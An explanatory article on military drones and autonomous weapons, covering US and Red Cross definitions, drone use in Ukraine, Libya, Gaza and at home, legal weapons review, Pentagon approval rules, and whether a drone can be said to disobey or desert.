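# Licensed military drones, and whether an autonomous machine can desert

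## Drones, autonomy and the human operator

A military drone is an uncrewed aircraft, boat or ground vehicle that armed forces use for surveillance, attack or both. A remote operator or onboard software steers it, and many drones combine the two. Aircraft are the most familiar kind. They range from small four-rotor helicopters (quadcopters) that a soldier can carry to aeroplanes such as the American Predator and Reaper, which crews on the ground can fly by satellite from another continent.

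States fly drones under many separate permissions. Government lawyers review a new weapon, senior officials approve it for service, export authorities license its sale, the supplier attaches terms, and a commander sets the limits of each mission. Drones still sometimes go outside those limits because of enemy radio jamming or human or software error. As software takes over more of the operator's work, such incidents become harder to classify. A soldier who leaves a post may be lost, disobedient or a deserter, but it is not obvious that any of these words fits a machine.

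### The parts of a drone

The airframe is the body of the drone, with its motor and its wings or rotors. Its sensors usually include a video or thermal camera and a satellite-navigation receiver, plus a radar on larger aircraft. A data link carries images from the sensors to the control station and the operator's commands back to the drone. The link may use radio, satellite or a thin optical cable that unspools behind the drone. The control station can be a handheld screen or a cabin with seats for a pilot and a sensor operator.

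Larger armed drones release missiles or bombs and return. A loitering munition has a warhead inside its airframe. It can circle over an area until there is something to attack, and it destroys itself in the strike. A surveillance drone has no weapon, but others often use its pictures to direct theirs.

Much of the pressure to make drones autonomous comes from the weaknesses of the data link to their operators. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, points out that long-range drones send so much data that satellite capacity limits how many a force can fly at once. Only states with communication satellites, or with allies who share theirs, can fly them. An enemy can jam the signal or attack the satellites, and a submarine drone that stays in regular contact risks detection. Sparrow also attributes the pressure to air combat, which may leave only seconds for a decision,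 and to human operators, who cost money and get tired on long, dull flights. Small drones flown by radio over a few kilometres don't need satellites, but an enemy can still jam their signals.

### Which tasks software can take over

The maker of a military drone can automate any of its tasks and leave the others to a person. Navigation software keeps the drone on a route. Search software flies a pattern over an area and points the camera. Recognition software compares the sensor data with stored patterns and labels an object as a tank, a truck or a person. Target selection means choosing which of those objects to attack. In the attack, the drone releases its weapon or dives at the target.

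Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack of June 2025 on airfields deep inside Russia, combined autonomous functions with human control. According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security analysis, the quadcopters could correct their flight path after losing the radio signal, identify and rank targets with onboard computer vision, and detonate on impact. Operators still picked the final targets on their screens.

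Some older weapons are more autonomous but use much simpler technology. The Israeli Harpy, from the early 1990s, detects and destroys enemy radar transmitters, and Just Security describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the American definition. Its recognition task is narrow because radars emit a signal it can detect. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reports that some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence and that many military drones are not autonomous weapons.

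People and ordinary vehicles are a much harder case. In Sparrow's example, software must distinguish a man with a rifle from a man with a folded umbrella, at any angle and in any light. Computer vision has improved a good deal since he wrote, but he also points out that correctly identifying a rifle or a tank does not settle whether the target is lawful. In some countries men carry guns as a matter of honour and take no part in the fighting, and a disused tank may stand in a playground for children to climb on.

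### The American and Red Cross definitions

Countries have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the policy known as Directive 3000.09, contains a set of definitions now used well beyond the department.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". Engaging a target means using force against it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system designed to let the operator stop an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track potential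 targets, show them to the operator, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target, as long as the operator chooses the target.

The common shorthand for these categories is a human "in the loop" (semi-autonomous), "on the loop" (operator-supervised) and "out of the loop" (fully autonomous). A person in the loop must pick a target before any attack begins, while a person on the loop can only stop an attack that would otherwise go ahead. US doctrine may be moving from the first arrangement toward the second. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, describes a revised US targeting doctrine that envisages a shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

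The Congressional Research Service explains that the American categories depend on the operator's role in choosing targets, not on how advanced the technology is. The US arms maker Anduril builds the Altius 600 and 700, drones that Just Security describes as able to carry out a whole attack by themselves. The company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which would put the operator "in the loop". Equipment capable of full autonomy can therefore count as semi-autonomous because its users intend to operate it that way.

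The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, mines and munitions that an operator guides by hand, so it does not cover a surveillance drone that flies its whole mission on its own. The weapons it does cover must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service stresses that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, observes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition, which a Senate draft of June 2026 would try to supply. The directive's wording may change too. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the president ordered the Pentagon to issue an update within 90 days of 5 June 2026, but the text of January 2023 is the latest public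 version.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapon systems in nearly the same words, as those that can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention after activation (ICRC, 2026). It adds that input from the environment triggers the strike on the basis of a generalized target profile, so the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where. In the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, the adviser Neil Davison gives the shape of a military vehicle and the movement of a person as examples of a profile, and says that the vehicle or the victim, rather than the user, triggers the strike.

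Article 36, in *Targeting people* (2019), breaks the same mechanism into steps. Sensors acquire data, algorithms classify the data against profiles that somebody encoded beforehand, and actuators apply force, with no person evaluating the data in between. (Article 36 is a British organisation that works on weapons policy.)

The two definitions agree on most weapons but can differ when the target is a group. Under the directive, an operator can select a particular formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, and the weapon remains semi-autonomous even if software chooses which tank it hits. That weapon is harder to classify under the ICRC's definition, because its user does not know which tank it will strike.

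### One drone under several headings

Suppose an operator watches a truck through the camera of a small armed drone and marks it as the target. Jamming then cuts the link. The operator can no longer confirm the attack or call it off, and what the drone does next depends on how the makers and the unit have set its software. The table applies both definitions to four possible settings.

| Setting after the link fails | US directive | ICRC definition |
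|---|---|---|
| The drone follows the marked truck and strikes it | Semi-autonomous: an operator selected the target and software only guides the drone to it | Probably outside the definition: a person chose this truck |
| The operator marked a particular convoy, and the drone strikes any truck in it | Semi-autonomous, if the convoy is still a "specific target group" | Arguably autonomous: the user does not know which truck the drone will hit |
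| The drone searches the area for any truck of the same type | Autonomous: a type of vehicle is not a specific target group | Autonomous: a generalized profile triggers the strike |
| The drone breaks off and flies back | Semi-autonomous: it engages only what an operator selected | Outside the definition: it applies no force without a person |

The airframe, camera and warhead are the same in every row. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, belonged in the top row. Just Security reports that they could pursue a selected target after the connection failed, though operators flew them until the final dive.

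Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts found twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected, and the directive has no rule on how strictly the limits of a group apply. It does require a weapon to end an engagement or get further input from the operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. With the link down, a drone cannot get that input, so on a strict reading it must stop when it reaches those limits.

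Supervision has a similar weakness. A weapon counts as operator-supervised because its design allows an operator to intervene. If the operator relies on a radio link and that link fails, they can no longer intervene, but the weapon is still classed as supervised.

Outsiders can seldom tell which setting a drone was using. A 2021 United Nations report described the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, being used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. Examining the wreckage might not settle the question, because the answer depends on both the software settings and the orders of the unit that launched the drone.

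### Two senses of autonomy

Engineers call a machine autonomous when it works without further input. In a paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2019) describes autonomous robots as systems that "operate without human intervention, based on interaction with their environment". This kind of autonomy comes in degrees and does not require understanding.

Philosophers usually use "autonomous", from the Greek for "self" and "law", to describe a person who governs herself by reasons. She can ask whether an order is right, accept or reject it, and answer for what she then does. Sparrow places this kind of autonomy and the autonomy of weapons on one scale. The low end is a weapon capable of some significant operation without direct human oversight, which can include an antipersonnel mine. The high end is a moral agent with free will who is responsible for its own actions, which today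 means a human being.

Autonomy in one sense often occurs without autonomy in the other. A soldier who carries out detailed orders under a sergeant's eye has little autonomy in the engineer's sense but full autonomy in the philosopher's. The opposite is true of a loitering munition that finds and destroys a radar without an operator. So hours of unsupervised flight are no evidence that a drone acts for its own reasons. Anyone who argues from the engineering sense to the philosophical one needs a further premise about what happens in the software.

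Sparrow himself focuses on the middle of the scale. He counts a weapon as autonomous if a force can task it with identifying and choosing targets without oversight, and if it is so complex that some uncertainty remains about what it will attack, and why, even when it works perfectly. The second condition excludes the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, but includes weapons that rely heavily on machine learning. People may struggle to explain the behaviour of such weapons without treating them as if they had beliefs and aims, an approach philosophers call the intentional stance. Sparrow puts quotation marks around "its" and "reasons" when he describes this. The caution is sound, because people may need to talk as if a machine had reasons only because they know so little about its workings.

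### Licences, limits and three kinds of departure

Several kinds of licence apply to military drones. In the broad sense, a licence is any limited permission to build, sell, field or use a drone, and a state, a commander or a supplier may give it. Its scope is the set of limits on user, place, time, targets, purpose and software version. One drone usually flies under several licences at once and can break one while keeping to the rest. For example, a drone with an unapproved software update breaks the limit on software version, but it may still hit exactly the vehicle named in its mission order.

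When a drone leaves its limits, the event could in principle be a fault, an act of disobedience or a desertion. American policy has a term only for the fault. The directive defines "failure" to include the "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed", and lists causes ranging from coding errors and jamming to human error and unforeseen situations on the battlefield. It calls a use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack an "unintended engagement". Both definitions refer to the intentions of people. The White House memorandum likewise defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", which makes a drone equipment that those individuals control and not a member of the chain.

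Officials wrote these definitions to run weapons programmes, and the definitions do not prove that a machine could never disobey. A claim that one had disobeyed would have to show that it recognised an order as an order and chose not to carry it out. Desertion also requires absence without permission and a further intent, such as never to return. A drone that turns for home when its link fails has left its task, but if its programmers told it to turn for home, it has followed its instructions.

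## How states use armed and surveillance drones today

A person chooses the target for most military drones in use in 2025 and 2026. The best evidence comes from Russia's war against Ukraine, where both armies rely on drones for most of their attacks. Heavy jamming of radio links has pushed both to automate the last part of the flight.

### Drone numbers in Ukraine and Russia

The typical weapon of this war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that a pilot steers using its live camera feed, usually straight into the target. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that drones account for roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides.

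Ukraine's drone output has grown so fast that its officials give different figures for it. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The army expected 3 million FPV drones in 2025, nearly 2.5 times the previous year's number (Euromaidan Press, *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine*, 2025). A deputy defence minister announced a plan to produce more than 7 million drones in 2026 (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Plans to Produce Over 7 Million Drones in 2026*). In July, however, President Zelensky spoke of 10 million a year and a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). He may have meant the current rate of production rather than a total for the calendar year.

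Figures for orders and deliveries are more reliable than claims about production. *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, puts the value of drone contracts in the first half of 2026 at about $7.5 billion, twice that of a year earlier. In October the ministry reported that deliveries had grown almost 3.7 times compared with the same period of 2025. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) describes this in its headline as a rise in production, which is a different quantity. All these figures come from a government that is also asking its allies for money, so they are best treated as rough estimates.

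Hodunova (2026) reports in *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* that the ministry also counts drone hits, with a total of over 1 million by mid-July and a monthly figure that rose from 105,800 in January to 200,218 in June. The total includes hits on enemy drones, ground robots and vehicles, so it does not measure deaths. The ministry separately reports that drones killed or seriously wounded 193,500 Russian soldiers in the same period. It attributes around 90 percent of its strikes on Russian targets to drones.

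CSIS counts about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities in October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. The Shahed is an Iranian-designed drone with a built-in warhead and a range of hundreds of kilometres.

Using drones in large numbers still takes many people. CSIS estimates that one FPV strike requires three to six people: a pilot for each drone, someone to monitor the sensors and jamming, an engineer to prepare the explosive, and a commander to decide on the attack. Both armies therefore have a reason to automate even where the radio link works.

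### How terminal guidance works

Terminal guidance, or last-mile targeting, is software that flies a drone through its final approach after a pilot has chosen the target. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, so an FPV drone tends to lose contact with its pilot just before impact. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even when the link works, the video may arrive two or three seconds late, which makes a moving vehicle very hard to hit.

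CSIS describes the procedure for the VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems in Ukraine:

1. Before the flight the crew enters a PIN code. Without it the targeting function stays off, which makes a captured drone less useful.
2. The pilot flies to the area by video, while the screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the link.
3. If jamming blocks the route, the pilot switches on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through.
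4. The pilot searches for a target, confirms it by eye and activates the lock.
5. The onboard computer takes over the steering. If the link survives, the pilot can still nudge the drone towards a thinner part of a tank's armour. If the link fails, the drone flies on to the point it has locked on to.

The lock depends on tracking an object from one video frame to the next. Simple systems follow a patch of pixels and can lose it in shadow or behind trees. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a small camera and computer, the TFL-1, that follows the object itself. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot flipped a switch and a red square appeared around a moving truck. One algorithm followed the truck, another controlled the flight, and a neural network kept correcting the truck's outline. The module costs about $70, according to the trade-press report *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits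 Hardware Reality* (DroneXL, 2025).

The module works over the last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. The pilot's decision is therefore recent when the drone hits, but 18 seconds is long enough for a civilian to walk up to a parked vehicle, and the software cannot take this into account. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the computer compares camera images with stored examples and steers towards a match, but does not "understand" the situation as an operator does.

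### How much it improves the hit rate

Interviewees told CSIS that guidance of this kind raises the share of successful strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, although its ranges imply anything from 3.5 to 8 times. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on the figures, but they use or sell the systems, and nobody had run a controlled comparison. Highly skilled pilots have less to gain from the software because, according to the same study, they already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without it.

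Other reports of higher hit rates have similar weaknesses. DroneXL cites preliminary data from one brigade whose hit rate rose from 20 to 80 percent. The companies behind the TFL-1 and the Vyriy-10 drone claim two to four times as many hits for about ten percent more money, but Defence Matters notes that they have published no independent test data.

*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes the most formal test so far, an official one from 2026. Drones from seven manufacturers had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each manufacturer had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed. The results show that the technique works with equipment from several makers, but they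 cannot confirm a hit rate of 80 percent in combat, because there were at most 21 flights and the paper does not mention jamming, decoys or civilian traffic.

It is also unclear how many drones carry such software. In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, a tiny share of that year's production. DroneXL (2026) describes last-mile targeting as standard practice across Ukraine's FPV fleet by October 2025, but in 2026 the ministry was still calling for the technology to "be scaled up". The ministry reported a tenfold rise in AI-guided hits since the start of the year but gave no starting number.

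### Drones that search for their own targets

A person still picks every target when a drone uses terminal guidance. DroneXL reports that Ukraine keeps this rule for long-range strikes because the drones spend hours over civilian areas. The Lyutyi, which reportedly accounts for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, can fly parts of its route alone. Drones of this class may follow more than 1,000 waypoints and compare camera footage with stored satellite and terrain data. According to CSIS, an operator still flies most of the Lyutyi's final approach by hand.

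Automation has gone further in air defence. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence minister announced that an interceptor drone had destroyed a Shahed over Kharkiv region with 95 percent of the process automated. The operator selected the target with one click, and software handled the flight and the final guidance (Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026)). A Shahed has no crew, so an error in intercepting one is less likely to kill someone than an error in attacking a truck.

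Some Ukrainian equipment could already attack without an operator selecting the target. ZIR, a targeting kit that fits many kinds of drone, can recognise infantry, civilian cars, trucks and tanks from a kilometre away. CSIS reports that users can program ZIR's autopilot to find and attack targets inside a given zone without any communication. A drone on such a mission would be an autonomous weapon under both the American and the Red Cross definitions. An expert interviewed by UNN describes a less autonomous option, in which the operator guides the drone to the target area and the drone searches on its own only if contact fails. He also warns that an error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians.

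There are now two serious claims that forces in the Ukraine war have used drones to find and attack targets without human help. A Ukrainian manufacturer told New Scientist that its quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in a test two years earlier. According to the summary in *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the unit sent ten drones towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. The article treats the test as a one-off and adds "if true", because the account depends on the manufacturer's word.

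The other claim concerns the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that Ukrainian military intelligence says can search for and select targets by itself. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that the V2U carries an AI computer module from the American company Nvidia and flies in groups of two to about six. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone and continues to deploy it despite civilian casualties. Its main evidence is that the intercepted V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them.

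A drone with no radio can't have a remote pilot, but it could still be flying to coordinates that somebody entered before launch. The claim that the V2U picks its own targets depends on how Ukrainian observers interpret its behaviour, and TechRadar notes that other sources have not confirmed it. CSIS is inconsistent in *Defining Autonomy*, writing in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

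*The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025) still described weapons completely beyond human control as largely "a conceptual possibility". In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said that autonomous weapons had reached the battlefield in Ukraine. The two statements concern different things, because a drone that hunts for trucks in a zone chosen by its crew is an autonomous weapon but is not completely beyond human control.

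### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim of an autonomous attack predates all of these and comes from the March 2021 report of the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo on the country. In 2020, forces of the government in Tripoli drove back the troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The experts wrote that during this fighting drones, or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", "remotely engaged" convoys and retreating troops, and that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity".

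The paragraph does not establish that a machine decided to kill a person, though many news reports took it as the first such case. It identifies no strike in which a Kargu-2 chose its target, and no victim of such a strike. Because the experts wrote "or", ordinary piloted drones may have carried out the attacks on the convoys. "Remotely engaged" suggests a distant operator rather than a weapon acting alone. The sentence about programming describes what the weapon could do without a link to its operator, but not which mode the crew had switched on.

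The report is vague partly because the experts only had to establish that the drone had reached Libya, in breach of the embargo, and not who had chosen each target. It is good evidence that a drone sold with autonomous functions took part in the war, but weak evidence that software selected a human being as a target.

### Why outsiders can rarely check a strike

People on the ground cannot tell from an explosion whether a pilot steered the drone all the way, marked the target and then lost the link, or never saw the target. The attacking force controls the records that would show which happened. Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that weapons with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds, making violations harder to verify and easier to deny. A piloted drone sends its video to a control station, where somebody can save it. Any recording made by a drone out of contact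 stays on board, where the warhead probably destroys it.

CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies encrypt their drones' onboard software to stop Russia from copying it. The same encryption would hide the targeting settings from a human-rights investigator who recovered a drone intact.

The parties' own statements are of limited help. A manufacturer may exaggerate a drone's autonomy to sell it. An army may deny that its own drones are autonomous to avoid legal trouble, or allege that the enemy's are to discredit the enemy. The footage units release usually shows hits they are proud of. Even a complete log could prove only that an operator clicked on a target, not how carefully the operator had looked.

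### Gaza, Iran and Sudan

Much of the controversy over AI in Gaza and Iran concerns software that searches intelligence data and recommends people or places to attack. Unlike an autonomous weapon, this software does not carry out attacks. Officers decide whether to attack, and they may use a crewed jet, a missile or a drone.

In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Lavender, an Israeli military program used in Gaza, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a bombing. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If +972's account is correct, a person approved each attack, but with little independent judgement.

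The US military has used AI tools in its operations in Iran, including tools from Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. The Pentagon is investigating a strike on an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg does not attribute it to an AI recommendation or to a drone. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation might prevent such errors, for example by automatically checking each target against public maps.

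CSIS argues that the distinction between recommending targets and selecting them will not last. It wants the American definition of an autonomous weapon to include command software once that software can select and engage targets without an operator. Ukraine's Delta system, which combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors into one picture, shows why. When software assigns hundreds of drones to tasks, the important choice may be made in the network before any drone takes off. For now, commanders decide whether to attack, but Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in October 2026 that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in war (Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026)).

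Drones can do a lot of damage without advanced AI, as Sudan's civil war shows. Both the army and its opponent, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, fly armed drones. In May 2025, drones struck Port Sudan, then the seat of the army-led government, for several days, hitting fuel depots and the airport. The army blamed the Rapid Support Forces. Fixed sites like these have known coordinates, so an attacker doesn't need software to recognise them.

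### Surveillance in war and at home

An unarmed drone can be as important to an attack as an armed one. In a 2024 demonstration in Ukraine, a V-BAT surveillance drone from the American company Shield AI flew 95 kilometres into contested territory and located a Russian Buk air-defence battery. It relayed the coordinates, and a rocket launcher struck the battery. According to CSIS, the drone is valuable partly because it can watch an area for eight to ten hours, while others manage one or two. The thermal camera on the Skydio X10D, another American drone in Ukrainian service, also helps because it can show whether a vehicle has been running recently or is abandoned.

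Governments use similar aircraft at their borders. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has flown unarmed Predators since 2005 to look for people and smugglers crossing between official checkpoints. In June 2025, CBP confirmed to the news site 404 Media that it was also flying Predators over the Los Angeles area during protests against immigration raids. It described the flights as support for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and as "officer safety surveillance", and it denied monitoring activities that the First Amendment protects.

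CBP thus claimed authority to assist other federal officers. That claim has some basis in statute, because the federal law that sets out the duties of CBP's air branch includes joint operations with ICE and other police agencies. But a camera used to protect officers at a protest also films the protesters, and CBP did not say in its explanation what happens to those images.

The constitutional limits on aerial surveillance are unsettled too. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986) the Supreme Court allowed police to look into a fenced garden from an aeroplane without a warrant. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's use of aircraft that recorded the movements of people across most of the city. A Predator circling over a protest for hours carries out more surveillance than the police did in *Ciraolo*, though it may record less than the Baltimore aircraft did.

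### The 2026 US targeting doctrine and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon approved its revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to fire at. It isn't classified, but the latest public version dates from 2018. The details here come from Bloomberg reporters who reviewed the new text. According to their story in NDTV, a new chapter on the future of targeting describes the move towards AI that initiates actions and adds that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

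Elsewhere, the doctrine warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them. The chapter forecasts what the military may need. It does not authorise any particular weapon, and the separate Pentagon directive on autonomy still applies. But planners and trainers work from doctrine, so the forecast may influence what the services ask industry to build.

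On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. He gave a team called Project Agincourt a year to build it. The command's forerunner, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, was set up in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for it in the 2027 budget (CSIS).

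*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo containing the latest timetable for the command. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. The command's approved mission is to work with industry to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. The published parts of the memo do not address who or what would select targets. A new unified combatant command also needs a statute from Congress. If Congress does not pass one, the project's leaders wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

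## What it means for a military drone to be licensed

The state that owns a military drone normally approves it in stages, from the legal review of the weapon to the order for a single mission. Foreign states on its route must also consent.

A drone's licence covers only what all of these permissions allow. If its certificate allows flight over cities but its mission order confines it to one valley until noon, nobody has permission to fly it over a city, or over the valley after noon.

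People and organisations hold the permissions that license a military drone. A car's roadworthiness certificate is similar in that it describes the car, but the owner is responsible for using the car without one. States issue driving licences to people who can understand the conditions, but no state issues a comparable licence to a drone.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The duty begins when a state studies or develops a weapon, and it also covers weapons bought abroad. An importer cannot rely on the exporter's review alone, because the two states may have joined different treaties.

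The reviewing lawyer first looks for a specific ban, such as the one on blinding lasers, and then applies the general rules. A weapon is unlawful if it is of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, if its users cannot direct it at a military target or limit its effects, or if they can expect it to cause widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage. The lawyer considers the weapon's normal, expected use, since people can misuse almost any weapon.

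Adding a missile to a surveillance drone can raise new legal questions. When the US Air Force set out to arm the Predator in 2000, government lawyers had to decide whether the armed drone was a ground-launched cruise missile, which a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union banned. They concluded that it was not, because the Predator was an aircraft meant to return from its missions.

Autonomous weapons make legal review harder. A lawyer reviewing an ordinary bomb can study its accuracy and blast and leave the choice of target to the commander. If software makes part of that choice, the lawyer also needs to know how reliably it tells a military truck from a civilian one, and in what terrain and weather. The lawyer can learn this only from the engineers' tests, and the results may not hold in untested conditions.

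More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Russia and China. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Iran, all major producers of military drones, have not. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that every state must review its weapons anyway, because a state cannot obey the other rules of war without knowing what its weapons do. Whether customary law contains a separate duty of review is disputed.

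The United States has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since 1974. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapons, requires a legal review when a service buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The review must cover domestic and international law, in particular the law of war.

Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, and only a minority of the parties are known to have a standing procedure for conducting them. The duty is therefore weak evidence that anyone examined a particular drone carefully.

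### Two senior approvals under Directive 3000.09

The American directive adds a political and military decision to the legal one. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

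At the first stage, the officials mostly judge designs and plans. They verify that the design allows for appropriate human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and minimises the chance of failure. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

Before the military can field the weapon, tests must have assessed it under realistic conditions, including enemy action against it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The legal review must be complete. Operators need adequate training and a clear way to switch functions on and off, and a monitoring system must be in place to detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures.

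Laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments can take place before the first review, Breaking Defense reported, citing Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the directive's 2023 revision. But a military service cannot avoid the second review by calling a combat deployment an experiment, because the directive counts any operational use as fielding, even of a prototype.

### Exemptions and waivers

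Four groups of weapons do not need the senior reviews:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed vehicles, or installations with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only materiel as targets, which means equipment and not people.
3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles on operations, again only against materiel.
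4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. A jammer that disables a drone's electronics is a likely example.

The interceptor that Ukraine demonstrated in June 2026 would fall into the first group if American forces used it the same way, because an operator picked the Shahed. If an interceptor chose among incoming Shaheds by itself while a soldier at the base watched and could stop it, the second exemption would probably apply. No exemption covers an autonomous weapon that selects people and uses lethal force against them, so the Pentagon could approve one only through the full review.

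The exempt weapons still need a legal review and realistic testing. The department must also document why each one qualifies, before development and again before fielding.

Because the first exemption depends on intended use, the directive bars the commanders of US forces in each region from using or modifying a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval. A unit that switches a drone the Pentagon approved as semi-autonomous into an autonomous mode exceeds the licence, even if the manufacturer built the mode in and the drone works perfectly.

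In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior reviews, so a weapon could reach the front without the three senior officials' approval. As worded, the waiver clause covers the review procedure and its checklists, but not the separate provisions that require a legal review, testing and a design that allows for human judgment.

### The rule to stop or ask

An autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that cannot finish an attack within its intended limits must stop or request input from its operator.

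Suppose a commander allows a loitering munition to search one valley for 20 minutes. The drone needs a clock, a stored boundary and a way to estimate its position even when the enemy jams satellite navigation. If it has found nothing after 20 minutes, or if its target drives out of the valley, the software has to break off. If the link is working, the operator can grant more time or a larger area.

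The rule does not specify what the drone does after it breaks off, so the designers must decide whether it flies home, lands or destroys itself. The limits also depend on what the commander and operator intend, but the software can enforce only the limits that someone has entered. A commander may assume that no one would attack beside a hospital, but the drone will not avoid the hospital unless its settings exclude the area.

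Testing and training must provide "sufficient confidence", rather than certainty, that the weapon will stay within its limits. In the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission.

### When a change ends an approval

An approval applies to a particular version of a weapon for a particular use. The directive lists five things that may take a modified weapon outside its earlier approval:

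- its algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments in which it will operate
- its intended targets
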